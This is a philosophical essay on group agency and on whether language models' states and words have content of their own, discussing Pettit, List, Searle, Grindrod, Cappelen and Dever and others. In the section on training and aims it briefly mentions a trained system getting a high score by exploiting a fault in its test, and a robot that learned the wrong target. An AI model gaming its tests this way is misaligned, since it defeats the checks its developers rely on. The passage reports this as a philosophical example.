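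Nobody has made a mistake in logic. Asha and Carol make up the majority on the danger, Bruno and Carol the majority on the device, and Asha and Bruno the majority on the loss, so no worker belongs to all three. In Kornhauser and Sager's less extreme example, a court should find a defendant liable only if he had a valid contract and broke it. Two of the three judges accept each point, but only one accepts both. That judge agrees with the verdict the court would reach by voting on the issues, whereas none of the workers agrees with giving up the pay rise.

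The questions can come up at different times. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on other things. Even if every member has a consistent budget in mind, a majority may favour more spending here too, which would leave the party with promises it cannot keep together. If it stands by its earlier votes, it must reject the new spending against the wishes of the majority. The outcome then depends on the order of the votes. If the party had settled defence and other spending first, the same members with the same opinions would have committed it to higher taxes.

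### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only method with this defect. List and Pettit prove a general result about procedures that turn members' judgments into a group's judgments. They consider a group of at least two people whose questions include two independent propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its denial. Each member's judgments are consistent, include whatever follows from them, and are complete, meaning that the member accepts either a proposition or its negation. The group's judgments should be rational in the same ways. The theorem is that no procedure can guarantee this and also meet three conditions:

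- It works for every combination of rational opinions that the members might hold.
- It treats members equally, so the result would be the same if any two of them exchanged opinions.
- It treats issues equally. The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what members think about that proposition, and the same pattern of votes has the same effect whatever the proposition is.

To see why, suppose a group has three members. One accepts P but not Q, another accepts Q but not P, and the third accepts both. P, Q, and the denial of "P and Q" then have two supporters each. Because the procedure treats members and issues equally, only the number of supporters can count, so the group must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept "P and Q" to be complete, since it does not accept the denial. But P follows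 from "P and Q", and the group does not accept P.

A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. If one member decides everything, the group no longer treats members equally. If the workers vote only on the three requirements, they no longer treat issues equally, because they do not vote on the pay rise itself. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that a group can also avoid the problem if, roughly, its members can line up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it stand to one side of all those who reject it. The three workers cannot line up this way, because on each requirement a different worker disagrees with the other two. All three would therefore have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

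Mongin describes the theorem as the first of a long list. The theorem does not determine which condition a group should give up, so it takes a further argument to show that groups will overrule their members.

### Why a group would overrule its members

Pettit argues that any group with a purpose faces great pressure to be consistent. Over time, it builds up a record of judgments about what it can do and how best to do it. Sooner or later, the record will support one answer to a new question while the members' votes support another. If the group tolerates the conflict, its actions will not serve a single purpose, and neither its members nor outsiders will take it seriously. So it will tend to reason from what it has already accepted, even when most of its members disagree with the conclusion. Pettit calls this "collectivizing reason".

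On this basis, List and Pettit claim that a rational group must sometimes hold views that its members do not. The argument shows that a rational group must sometimes depart from the majority on some question, but not quite that it must hold a view that *no* member holds. The workers could let their vote against the sacrifice stand and overrule the majority on the loss of pay, and the group would then hold exactly Carol's opinions. Pettit accepts that groups sometimes go back on earlier commitments in this way, but he thinks that nobody could take a group seriously if it always did so. Groups that usually keep their earlier commitments can therefore be expected to make judgments that no member shares, though a group could be rational without doing so.

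List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, add that such judgments are not mysterious, because they depend on the members' judgments taken as sets, not one proposition at a time. Someone who knows each worker's whole set of opinions and the group's procedure can work out what the group will conclude about the sacrifice, but knowing only that all three workers oppose it is not enough.

A group can also form an intention that no member shares. When the chair announces that the group will give up the pay rise, no worker yet intends the group to do so. Pettit says that the workers form such intentions afterwards, because of the group's decision. Ludwig, who traces a company's intentions to people acting in roles, could answer that each worker already intended the group to do whatever its votes on the requirements supported.

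### The workers and a pocket calculator

The example refutes a simple account of group attitudes that Pettit attributes to the philosopher Anthony Quinton. According to Quinton, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. If a group held a judgment only when all or most of its members did, the workers in the example could not be committed as a group to a sacrifice that all of them oppose. Anyone who keeps Quinton's account has to deny that the group has made a judgment.

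But a group's judgment can differ from every member's and still get its content from the members. If someone types 7,919 × 6,841 into a calculator, it displays 54,173,879, a result that probably nobody had thought of before. On the usual view, the display is still about that number only because people designed the calculator to do arithmetic and read its digits as numerals. Similarly, the workers chose the rule that combines their votes, and the judgment "We should give up the pay rise" is about pay because that is what they mean by the words.

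The workers' disagreement with the result does not make it the group's own judgment. If a shopkeeper is sure that she made a profit this year but her calculator shows a loss, her refusal to believe the figure does not make it the calculator's own opinion.

In one respect, the calculator has a better claim to content of its own than the group does. None of the calculator's parts understands numbers, so one can at least ask whether its states are about numbers because of what those states do. The workers, however, understand every proposition they vote on, and a critic can explain the content of the group's judgment entirely by what the workers understand.

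Pettit considers the view that a state has a definite content only if natural selection or training has given it one. He replies that this is no difficulty for groups, because their judgments "inherit determinacy" from the words that members use to express them. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that a group's judgments have definite content. But inherited content is derived, so the reply concedes the point to a critic who says that the group's content is borrowed.

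### How a group corrects itself

The strongest reply is that a well-run group keeps track of the judgments it has accepted and revises them when they conflict, whereas a calculator never checks its results against earlier ones.

Pettit develops this reply against Thomas Hobbes in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*. As Pettit reads him, Hobbes thought that every corporate body borrows its mind. A body under one ruler borrows the ruler's mind, and a body under a committee borrows whatever majority voting produces, much as if it had consulted a machine. Pettit answers that a group that simply followed the majority would be liable to contradict itself, and nobody could do business with it. Its members need feedback on what their votes add up to, and a way to correct any inconsistency.

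In one method, the straw vote, the members check after each vote whether the result fits what the group has already accepted. If it does not, they discuss which judgment to revise. The workers might stand by their votes on the three requirements and give up the pay rise, or decide that they had been too optimistic about the device. No rule settles this choice in advance, so Pettit thinks they are making up the group's mind rather than discovering it.

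Pettit goes too far when he says that members cannot rely on *any* mechanical rule. The theorem excludes only rules that meet all of its conditions, and voting on the three requirements alone is both mechanical and consistent. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, quotes a better argument from Pettit's other work. If earlier votes always settle later ones, a group can never respond to an unwelcome conclusion by giving up one of its premises, as a sensible person sometimes would. All three workers think the sacrifice is a bad idea, which may be evidence that one of the majorities was wrong, but the group can use that evidence only if it can reopen the earlier questions.

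A group that keeps its judgments consistent can also answer for them. Pettit distinguishes between reporting an attitude and avowing it. Someone who reports that a friend intends to come to a party can later explain that she misread him. If she says "I'll be there" about herself, she can later say that she changed her mind, but not that she was mistaken about what she intended. A company's officers avow intentions on its behalf. If they agree to repay a loan by a certain date, shareholders cannot claim that the officers misread the company's intention, because the officers formed that intention by making the agreement.

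An unorganized population is not at fault if its opinions, taken together, are inconsistent. A poll may find that the public wants lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. Pettit points out that this is no reason to criticize the public, since each person's views may be consistent. A party that adopted the same programme would deserve criticism.

This makes the group unlike the calculator. If a calculator gives incompatible answers, its owner repairs it or throws it away rather than asking it to justify itself. However, self-correction is better evidence that the group is *bound* by its judgments than that it gives them their content, since the workers check the minutes by reading them. The reply is therefore strongest for someone who accepts Brandom's account of content. A follower of Searle can accept everything Pettit describes and say that the workers have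 bound themselves to act on a document.

### Pettit's answers to the charge of fiction

A critic can also accept that groups correct themselves and still call group agents a fiction. The charge is old. In 1246 Pope Innocent IV described corporate bodies, such as the University of Paris, as instances of a *persona ficta*. According to Pettit, theologians generally took this to mean a pretend person, while legal and political thinkers took it to mean a real but artificial person, made by human beings. Pettit agrees with the legal and political thinkers.

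Pettit's main argument is that a group that reasons from its own record has all the functional marks of a subject with beliefs and intentions. Within its limited field, it acts on its goals in the light of its judgments, and it revises those judgments when the evidence changes. Anyone who denies that it has beliefs and intentions must therefore say what is missing. He considers several suggestions:

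- A mind has to consist of inherently mental material. Pettit answers that there seems to be nothing inherently mental about the biological material of human brains either.
- The right behaviour does not count if someone produces it by remote control or has rigged it in advance. Pettit answers that a group forms its judgments internally.
- Counting the group as well as its members would be counting the same thing twice. Pettit answers that the group could not exist without members, but that it forms attitudes they do not have.

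Another argument compares companies with markets. People say that "the market thinks" bank shares are overpriced, but a market is only a web of contracts and has no opinions. If a company is also a web of contracts, talk of what it thinks should be equally figurative. Pettit replies that the same reasoning would show that animals are not agents, since they consist of cells, as trees do, and trees are not agents. Unlike a market, a company has a decision-making structure that lets people predict how it would respond to new evidence.

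The reply about markets is sound, but the reply about material does not fully answer Searle, whose claim concerns the brain's causal powers and not what it is made of. Pettit accepts that groups are not centres of sentience, and describes them as persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". So his only answer to someone who thinks that content requires consciousness is to reject that requirement. The reply about rigging works well for the three workers, who chose their own rule, but is less convincing for a company whose founders wrote its rules and then left.

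Moen (2023) takes up the question again in *Groups as fictional agents*, as a critic of List and Pettit. In other work, Moen accepts that people may be right to hold some groups responsible, but denies that treating groups as agents helps predict and explain what those groups do. He thinks List and Pettit do not fully appreciate how members act strategically towards one another.

The pay rise example supports Moen's argument well. If the workers can foresee that a vote on the three requirements will endorse the sacrifice, Asha has a reason to vote that the danger is not serious, although she thinks it is. Her vote and Bruno's are enough to defeat the sacrifice. The minutes then record that the danger is not serious, while two of the three workers believe it is. Someone who treated the minutes as the group's belief might predict that the group would turn down a free safety inspection, whereas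 someone who knew what the workers want would predict that it would accept.

A defender of group agency can reply that the minutes may still bind the group. If the company later turns down the inspection because the minutes describe the danger as not serious, its record has guided what it does, even though Asha's vote was insincere. Groups will differ in whether this happens, so Moen's objection may be right about the workers and wrong about a large company that follows its files.

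### Who makes the group agent?

Townsend asks how a collection of people could turn itself into an agent. On Pettit's account, the members do this by committing themselves to reason as a group. Townsend suspects that only something that is already an agent could make such a commitment.

He first questions whether the workers' situation has to be a problem for them. Suppose a television station asks three viewers whether it should drop *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men* to make room for Olympic diving. Two want the diving, two want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and two want to keep *Mad Men*. The majorities want incompatible things, but nobody would call the viewers irrational, because they are just three people who disagree. Likewise, a court that accepts both points and acquits the defendant is irrational only if it is more than three judges who disagree. Calling it irrational therefore seems to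 assume that it is already a single subject.

Pettit answers that courts and companies, unlike the viewers, have a purpose. Townsend accepts this, because a shared purpose can consist of individuals' intentions, much as in Bratman's analysis of shared intention, and need not belong to a group mind. If the viewers pooled their money and bought the station, the conflict between their preferences would become a problem for them too.

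Townsend objects more strongly to the step from sharing a purpose to reasoning as a group. He argues that this step requires members to put the group's conclusions before their own, and so to act as parts of its machinery and not as agents. He doubts that anyone can intend to do this. He compares it to wanting to discover by accident that one's partner is having an affair, which one can wish for but not intend, because any effort to bring it about would stop the discovery from being accidental. He thinks the straw vote does not help either. On his reading of Pettit, reasoning is a way for an agent to control its own rationality, and here the agent would have to be the group that the members are still trying to create.

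The comparison with the affair is unconvincing because planning to accept a group's decisions is not self-defeating in the way that planning an accident is. A juror can intend to abide by the verdict, and a worker who asks her colleagues to reconsider the device acts as an agent while helping the group correct itself. The workers could also adopt the straw vote as individuals at their first meeting, just as Mara and Tom founded a company without first being one.

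Townsend has therefore not shown that Pettit's account is circular, but his question about who does the reasoning still applies after the group is founded. Suppose Bruno notices that two resolutions conflict, and the three workers decide which to revise. A critic can say that the workers did all the reasoning and that nothing in the group changed except its minutes.

Townsend tentatively suggests that groups become agents partly because other people recognize them as such, an idea he takes from Brandom's reading of Hegel. This fits how suppliers and courts hold a company responsible for what it says. But it also makes the company's standing as an agent depend on outsiders, and a critic will see this as another form of borrowing. On Brandom's view, though, individual people depend on one another for their standing in the same way, so this dependence would not by itself distinguish companies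 from people.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

*How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* distinguishes evidence of how a system interacts with its impersonal surroundings from evidence of how it interacts with others, and argues that, in practice, only the second kind can establish that a group is an agent. Pettit (2023) similarly includes a capacity for commitment among five elements of group agency. But a company that is merely a front for its owner can also sign contracts and keep them. To rule out that a group is such a front, one has to know how it arrives at the commitments it keeps.

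Suppose the workers bought the device two years ago and their minutes record that it works, but the maintenance log now lists several failures. In one version, Carol reads the log, remembers the resolution and asks for a new vote. Her beliefs and the group's procedure explain everything that happens. In the second, a technician who has never seen the resolution sends the log to an insurer's inspector, who withdraws his approval. A payroll clerk who knows only that the pay deductions require a current approval then suspends the deductions and puts the matter on the next agenda. The company has begun to correct its judgment, although nobody has compared the judgment with the evidence. The second version is stronger evidence that the group reasons, because no individual did the reasoning.

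The second version faces a different objection, because the less the people involved understand about the correction, the more it resembles a thermostat switching off the heating. A defender of group agency therefore also needs evidence that the company can correct various kinds of conflict. If it can deal only with lapsed approvals, the people who wrote that rule deserve the credit. The case for the company is stronger if it also finds and repairs kinds of conflict that nobody planned for, with different people contributing each time.

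Another test is whether the company would still act on the consequences of its earlier judgments if new workers with different opinions replaced the old ones. If its conduct changed as soon as they arrived, the judgments probably belonged to the old workers. Where members have voted insincerely, one can also check whether the company's later behaviour follows its recorded judgments or its members' real opinions.

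All of these tests concern whether the reasoning belongs to the group. Testing whether the content belongs to the group would require separating what a group's state is about from what the members take it to be about. Suppose the minutes authorize regular payments for "the guard", and the workers gradually start using that phrase for a different machine, but the company still pays for and inspects the original device. If the company's state is still about that device, the members' current understanding of the words does not determine its content. The vote on the pay rise cannot provide such evidence, because the group's judgment there is simply a sentence that the workers understand.

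## Trained AI systems and the sources of their content

The workers who vote on a pay rise can read their own minutes, but nobody reads a language model's internal states in that way, so it is harder to see who could be giving them content. The candidates are the model's programmers, its users and the people who wrote its training text. Any of them might give the model's sentences a meaning, but that would not settle whether they also supply the content of its internal states and goals, as premise 3 of the objection claims.

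### How a model gets its parameters

A language model begins as a program with billions of parameters set to random numbers. The training procedure gives it the start of a passage, such as "Wheat bread contains", and the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the passage continued with "gluten" and the model gave that word a low probability, the procedure calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and changes them all slightly to make "gluten" more likely next time. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. In later stages, people or automatic tests rate the model's answers, and the procedure makes highly rated answers more likely. Programmers write the procedure and choose the text and the ratings, but nobody writes the final parameters, and usually nobody can say what a particular one does.

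### Words copied from other people's words

Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains how the people who wrote the training text could give a language model's output its meaning. On the view the paper calls bibliotechnism, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopier shows how a machine without intentions can produce meaningful words. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because of its causal connection to the word the biographer wrote.

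Language models, however, often produce sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no original to copy. To see how a new sentence could inherit a meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with a simpler program, which picks single words at random from its training text and copies them out in a row. Each word keeps its meaning, as it would on a photocopy. Nearly all the strings are gibberish, but very rarely the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They judge that even this string means nothing as a whole, because nothing in the process connected the words with one another.

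A program that chooses each word based on the previous thousand will reproduce passages from its training text, and its sentences will mean what the originals meant. Between these extremes is a program that replaces the names in an existing sentence with other names from the text. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is meaningful. The name comes from one place and the rest of the sentence from another, and the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure.

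Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model preserves intelligibility. Preserving grammar would not be enough, because some grammatical strings make no sense. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. As a rough test, they consider what a model would produce if its training text were different. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So on their account, a model's new sentences inherit from human writers both their words and whatever binds the words together. This includes the model's false sentences, since they can be intelligible too.

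### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald defend this account but then raise a problem for it. They asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, nobody in its training text had used the name for him. In a harder version of the problem, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. No human author can have referred to the parts, because they did not exist until the model drew them.

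If the new names refer to anything and the model has no intentions, some other people must supply the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups:

- **Raters**, who judge the model's answers in later training. But models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and they could probably invent names too.
- **Designers.** A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and its makers' general intentions explain why the display refers to that temperature. But one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
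- **Users who write prompts.** But a program that strings words together at random might produce the same prompt by chance, and the model's reply would seem just as meaningful.
- **Readers.** This is the option they find most promising, but readers can find meaning in too much. Suppose a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain. English speakers could learn about the next day's weather from the croak, but it would not be an English word.

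On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald therefore think the new names are some evidence that language models have intentions. They connect this with interpretationism, a view they find in Dennett and Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well, by yielding accurate predictions easily and in a wide range of circumstances. For example, suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. If we assume the model believes this, we can predict that it will describe Lu as teaching students and reading French. This would be hard to predict from the model's parameters.

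The Robespierre case is weaker evidence than the picture case. If a fault in a word processor replaced "Robespierre" with a random name throughout a biography, the new name would seem to refer to him, although the word processor intended nothing. The model may be doing something similar with what it has absorbed about Robespierre, so that the new name takes over the old one's reference. In the picture case, there is no old name to replace. A bibliotechnist can still reply that invented names, unlike the rest of the text, mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply, though it requires denying that some seemingly meaningful text is meaningful.

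Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, attributes the content of ChatGPT's sentences mainly to its designers. He and his son are both called Samuel, and he imagines that they share an email account. A message from the bank addressed to "Samuel" refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either in mind. The general intentions of the bank's programmers and employees are enough to determine which one. Similarly, he argues, ChatGPT's designers set out to build something that uses words as people do, and they succeeded. Its sentences can therefore be true or false, just as a thermostat's display can be.

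Wheeler is replying to the philosopher Steffen Koch, who thinks that a model inherits the reference of names from its training text much as people do from earlier speakers. Wheeler objects that training uses the text only as data about word sequences. He compares it to counting how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer, which someone could do without caring what either of them meant. The comparison understates what training extracts, because shuffling all the words in the books would leave the count unchanged, but a model trained on the shuffled books would learn almost nothing. Wheeler himself thinks that the trained model has implicitly absorbed a theory of what words mean. He also agrees with Koch that an accidental duplicate of the model, which had never been trained on human writing, would not state truths.

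The case of the two teams with the same model remains a difficulty for Wheeler, since the first team did not set out to build something that talks. But a thermostat's reading is a standard example of derived content, so if he is right, ChatGPT's sentences have derived content too. They also have derived content on Lederman and Mahowald's account of inherited meaning.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

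Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's sentences have even derived meaning. They argue as follows:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions and other attitudes lie behind it.
2. Language models do not have the right attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for step 1 with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, as everyone else can see, so her listeners naturally think she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" meant. They then generalize, arguing that any string of letters could belong to infinitely many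 possible languages, so a speaker's attitudes must determine which conventions apply. If Sita says there is something in the boot, she may mean a shoe or part of a car, depending on whether she is speaking Canadian or British English. These attitudes need not be conscious. In the first example, it is enough that the concept of the animal, and not the concept of the cricket bat, led her to speak.

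In support of step 2, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that tokens often do not correspond to words, and that the same kind of network can process images, proteins or brain scans. They infer that nothing in a model's internal code marks it as about language. Training also rewards only the prediction of tokens, so if a model has any beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to follow which. A New Yorker who gives directions from Jackson Heights to New York University remembers where the F train goes, whereas a model has stored only statistics about sequences. People find its answer meaningful because they pretend that a competent speaker produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning, and compare it to the meaning someone might read into an ant's trail that happened to look like a sentence. On their view, a model's sentences are more like the thirsty lawn than like a map,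 which does have meaning, although that meaning is derived.

They accept, however, that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the photocopier preserves what Carson meant. So the intentions in step 1 need not belong to whatever produced the output, and the question is whether training also preserves what writers meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it does not. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else were the same, a model trained on the community's writing would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. But this argument would also rule out meaningful photocopies. A photocopier would treat the two languages alike too, yet its copies would still mean what the community's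 writers meant, because a process can pass on a meaning without being able to detect it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also seem to be mistaken about how the models work. They write that a model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word stands for an animal or a piece of sporting equipment. That is true only at the start. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that current models replace each word's initial vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors for the words around it, and repeat this through many layers. By the end, "bat" has different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. This shows that the model can distinguish the two uses, though not that it has two concepts, as Sita does.

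### Judging a model by theories of language

Grindrod thinks philosophers have been applying the wrong theories. Most ask whether a model meets the conditions for having meaningful mental states. He suggests asking whether it meets the conditions for using a word meaningfully. These conditions may be easier to meet because a speaker can rely on a language that already exists.

Grindrod first adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly and can add information about it, from its consumers, who only pick up that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet people use it to refer to him. Grindrod argues that language models are also consumers of names, because they have stored the relevant information. Even fairly early models, for example, had some success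 identifying whether a name in a sentence belongs to a person, a place or an organization. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops this condition and suggests that the rest of a conversation might determine which Aristotle a speaker is talking about.

Grindrod also draws on Ruth Millikan, who thinks that words, like biological traits, have a history of being reproduced. People keep using "rain" because speakers and hearers both benefit when hearers come to believe something true about the weather. A new use of the word is meaningful if this history helps explain why it occurred. The history does not explain an ant's trail, but Grindrod thinks it helps explain why a language model produces a particular word, since training made the model sensitive to where and why people have used that word.

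These accounts, unlike Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, do not require each use of a word to have an intention behind it. But Grindrod's claim that models are *only* consumers is hard to reconcile with Lederman and Mahowald's picture. A model that draws a shape, names it and then describes it has as direct a connection with the shape as anyone, so it seems to be the producer of a small naming practice. Models that take in images or sound may also be in direct contact with some of the things they name. Keshet doubts that this contact is significant, citing studies in which such models describe things that are not there because patterns in text outweigh what the image or sound contains. This is a fair criticism of particular systems, but engineers may be able to fix the problem.

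### What training could make a state be about

Even if Grindrod is right about words, a model could use them meaningfully without believing anything. Teleosemantics offers a way for the model's internal states to have content too. On this kind of theory, a state is about a condition if the mechanism that uses the state developed as it did because the state corresponded to that condition in the past. The state is in error when it occurs without the condition.

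Suppose Mara and Tom's bakery trains a small network to order flour. Each week, a scoring program counts the loaves thrown away and the customers who left without bread, and the training procedure adjusts the network to keep both numbers low. Its internal states might acquire content as follows:

1. By chance, one of the network's internal states tends to rise when demand for rye bread rises.
2. When the state rises, the network orders more rye flour, and this improves its score.
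3. Because the score improves, the procedure strengthens the connections that produce the state and those that link it to the orders.
4. The state now has the function of corresponding to demand for rye bread, so it is in error if it is high when demand is low.

Nobody at the bakery needs to know that the state exists. This distinguishes it from an ordering rule that a manager keeps because she has noticed that it tracks demand.

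It is less clear how to apply the theory to a language model, because its basic training rewards it only for predicting words, not for doing anything with the things those words refer to. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that this task concerns only relations between words, and so cannot give a model states that are about the world. Grindrod agrees, and imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions do not refer to anything. The model could learn to predict the next word very well, even though there would be nothing for its states to be about.

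But real training text differs from this imaginary language, because the world affects which words occur together. "Rye" appears near "gluten" partly because rye contains gluten. A state of the model that corresponds to this fact could improve predictions, and training could preserve the state for that reason. A critic can reply that the state corresponds equally well to a fact about the *words* "rye" and "gluten". Teleosemantics faces the same difficulty with the frog, whose signal corresponds both to flies and to small dark moving things.

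Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think later training may settle the matter. If people rate answers for truth, a model's success depends on how the world is as well as on which words are likely. Grindrod objects that models were already impressive without this training, so it would be strange if such a marginal procedure determined whether they had content. But what makes a model impressive need not be what gives its states content. Developers also now train models at length on tasks such as repairing software, where each repair passes or fails tests. If training preserves a state because it helped to find faults in programs, that state has at least as good a claim to be about those faults as the bakery network's state has to be about demand.

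### Aims without ancestors or a designer

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make a similar claim about aims. They discuss two familiar ways a thing can acquire an aim. A heart's aim is to circulate blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, and an orange juicer's aim is to extract juice because its designers meant it to. They think neither fits ChatGPT well, because it has no ancestors or genes, and programmers designed the code that begins the training but not the resulting network. They propose instead that ChatGPT gets its aims from its developmental history. During training, network settings that score well persist and those that score badly fade away. If such feedback can create aims in evolution, Cappelen and Dever say, it would be "unacceptably anthropocentric" to deny that it can do so in training.

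Training resembles evolution only loosely, because it usually makes small changes calculated to reduce the error in a single network, rather than choosing among a population of rival networks. This is closer to learning than to natural selection, but the difference hardly matters because teleosemantics allows for functions that come from learning.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT aims at truth. But basic training rewards a model for matching its training text, including any falsehoods. They quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who suggests that models aim at plausibility instead, and answer that people also make things up and hold biased beliefs but still aim at truth. Their reply explains how something could aim at truth and often miss, but it does not show that basic training favoured truth over plausibility. The case for an aim at truth therefore depends on the later ratings.

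Cappelen and Dever also assume that ChatGPT has aims of some kind, and look to its history to explain them. They think its abilities are evident to anyone who has had it answer a question. They add that the impression of talking to an agent fades quickly with ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, but persists with current models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* replies that the impression might persist only because better performance produces a stronger illusion. If so, a model's history can explain how it *could* have aims, but something else is needed to show that it does.

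A critic may object that people chose what the training rewards, so the system's aims derive from them. Dennett's sleeper similarly gave her robot the aim of protecting her. Cappelen and Dever consider a version of this objection about wellbeing, in which achieving such goals benefits the trainer, not the model. They compare the model to a child whose interest is her own even though her parents encouraged it.

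Dog breeding is a closer parallel to AI training. For generations, farmers chose what to reward by letting only the best herding dogs breed. When a sheepdog sees a lamb leave the flock, what it sees does not depend on how the farmer interprets the dog. The farmers' choices explain why the dog has its abilities, so the abilities are derived in origin, but their content is not derived.

A trained system's states can also differ in content from what its trainers intended. Suppose engineers reward a robot for picking ripe tomatoes, but all the ripe tomatoes in the training greenhouse are red and all the unripe ones are green. In another greenhouse, the robot ignores ripe yellow tomatoes. If the engineers' intentions determined what its detector is about, the detector would be about ripeness and the robot would be making mistakes. But the robot's behaviour and history fit redness just as well.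 Training sometimes produces a goal that the developers did not want, such as getting a high score by exploiting a fault in the test, and that goal can hardly derive from their intentions. A critic such as Searle can still say that the system only behaves as if it had the goal, but this is a different objection from saying that its content is derived, and it needs a separate argument, such as one from consciousness.

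### Cappelen and Dever on intrinsic intentionality

Cappelen and Dever answer the charge that language models have only derived intentionality. They imagine that Alex thinks, "Quarks come in three colors." Her thought has this content because the sentence already had it, and she could not think about quark colors until she had learned that part of the language. Her perceptual beliefs do not depend on language in this way, but evolution shaped the systems that produce them. In both cases, the content originates outside Alex. If that makes her beliefs derived, derived intentionality does not prevent a system from having beliefs.

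They then consider several reasons why someone might say that Alex's intentionality is intrinsic after all, and try to extend each to language models:

- Her connection with other speakers gives her thoughts content. ChatGPT is connected with speakers through its training text.
- Her states count as intrinsic simply because they are beliefs. In that case, anyone who grants that a model has beliefs must grant that its intentionality is intrinsic.
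- It is up to her what she believes. Without some further argument, they think, the same goes for a model.
- She can use a word to mean something other than its usual meaning. A model can also do this on request.

The first half of this reply treats a thought as derived whenever its content originated outside the thinker. That is too broad, since it would also make a pupil's belief about Napoleon derived if she learned it from her teacher. By the same reasoning, if learning from other people's sentences does not make Alex's thought derived, then training on other people's sentences is not enough to make a language model's states derived.

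The rest of the reply is weaker because it assumes part of what is in dispute. Searle would not grant that a model has beliefs or decides what to believe. Keshet likewise argues that even when a model generates several lines of reasoning and picks one, it selects by likelihood, consistency or some external score, without recognizing any of them as a reason. The comparison with Alex therefore shows that if a model's states have content, that content need not be derived.

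### Looking inside a model

Researchers can investigate whether a model has such states by examining its internal activity. They often use a probe, a small program trained to read some property off the model's vectors. Grindrod reports that probes have detected parts of speech in the language model BERT, as well as whether two expressions refer to the same thing. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it.

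Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and observing the effect. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model a sentence that breaks off after "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it supplied "Austin". They broke the model's activity down into components and found a group that seemed to stand for Texas, which the prompt never mentions. The model answered "Sacramento" when they replaced that group with the one for California, and "Atlanta" when they used the one for Georgia. They report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

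This result counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's picture of a model that has stored only statistics about token sequences. The model reached "Austin" through an intermediate state that plays much the same role as a New Yorker's memory of where the F train goes. The effect of the swap also does not depend on what anyone calls the components. But the experiment cannot settle whether the state is about Texas itself or about the *word* "Texas", because either would lead to the name of the capital. It also cannot show that the model believes anything. For an interpretationist, that depends on the model's overall behaviour, and for Searle it depends on consciousness.

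### Tortoreto on answerability

Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, argues that a language model's intentionality is derived but goes well beyond that of words on a page or symbols on a map, because the model produces new content and adapts it to the context. He therefore calls it "dynamic". He argues that it is still not original because a language model, unlike a subject with original intentionality, cannot be answerable for its commitments. In his view, neither a lack of consciousness nor the material the system consists of keeps it from being original.

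To isolate this difference, Tortoreto compares language models with people's implicit beliefs. Both consist of distributed patterns that form through statistical learning and are hard to inspect, so their physical form cannot be what separates them. The difference, he says, is that a person can be answerable for her commitments, while a model works with a meaning it does not own and human feedback adjusts it to other people's norms. He allows that a machine with a very different architecture could in principle become answerable.

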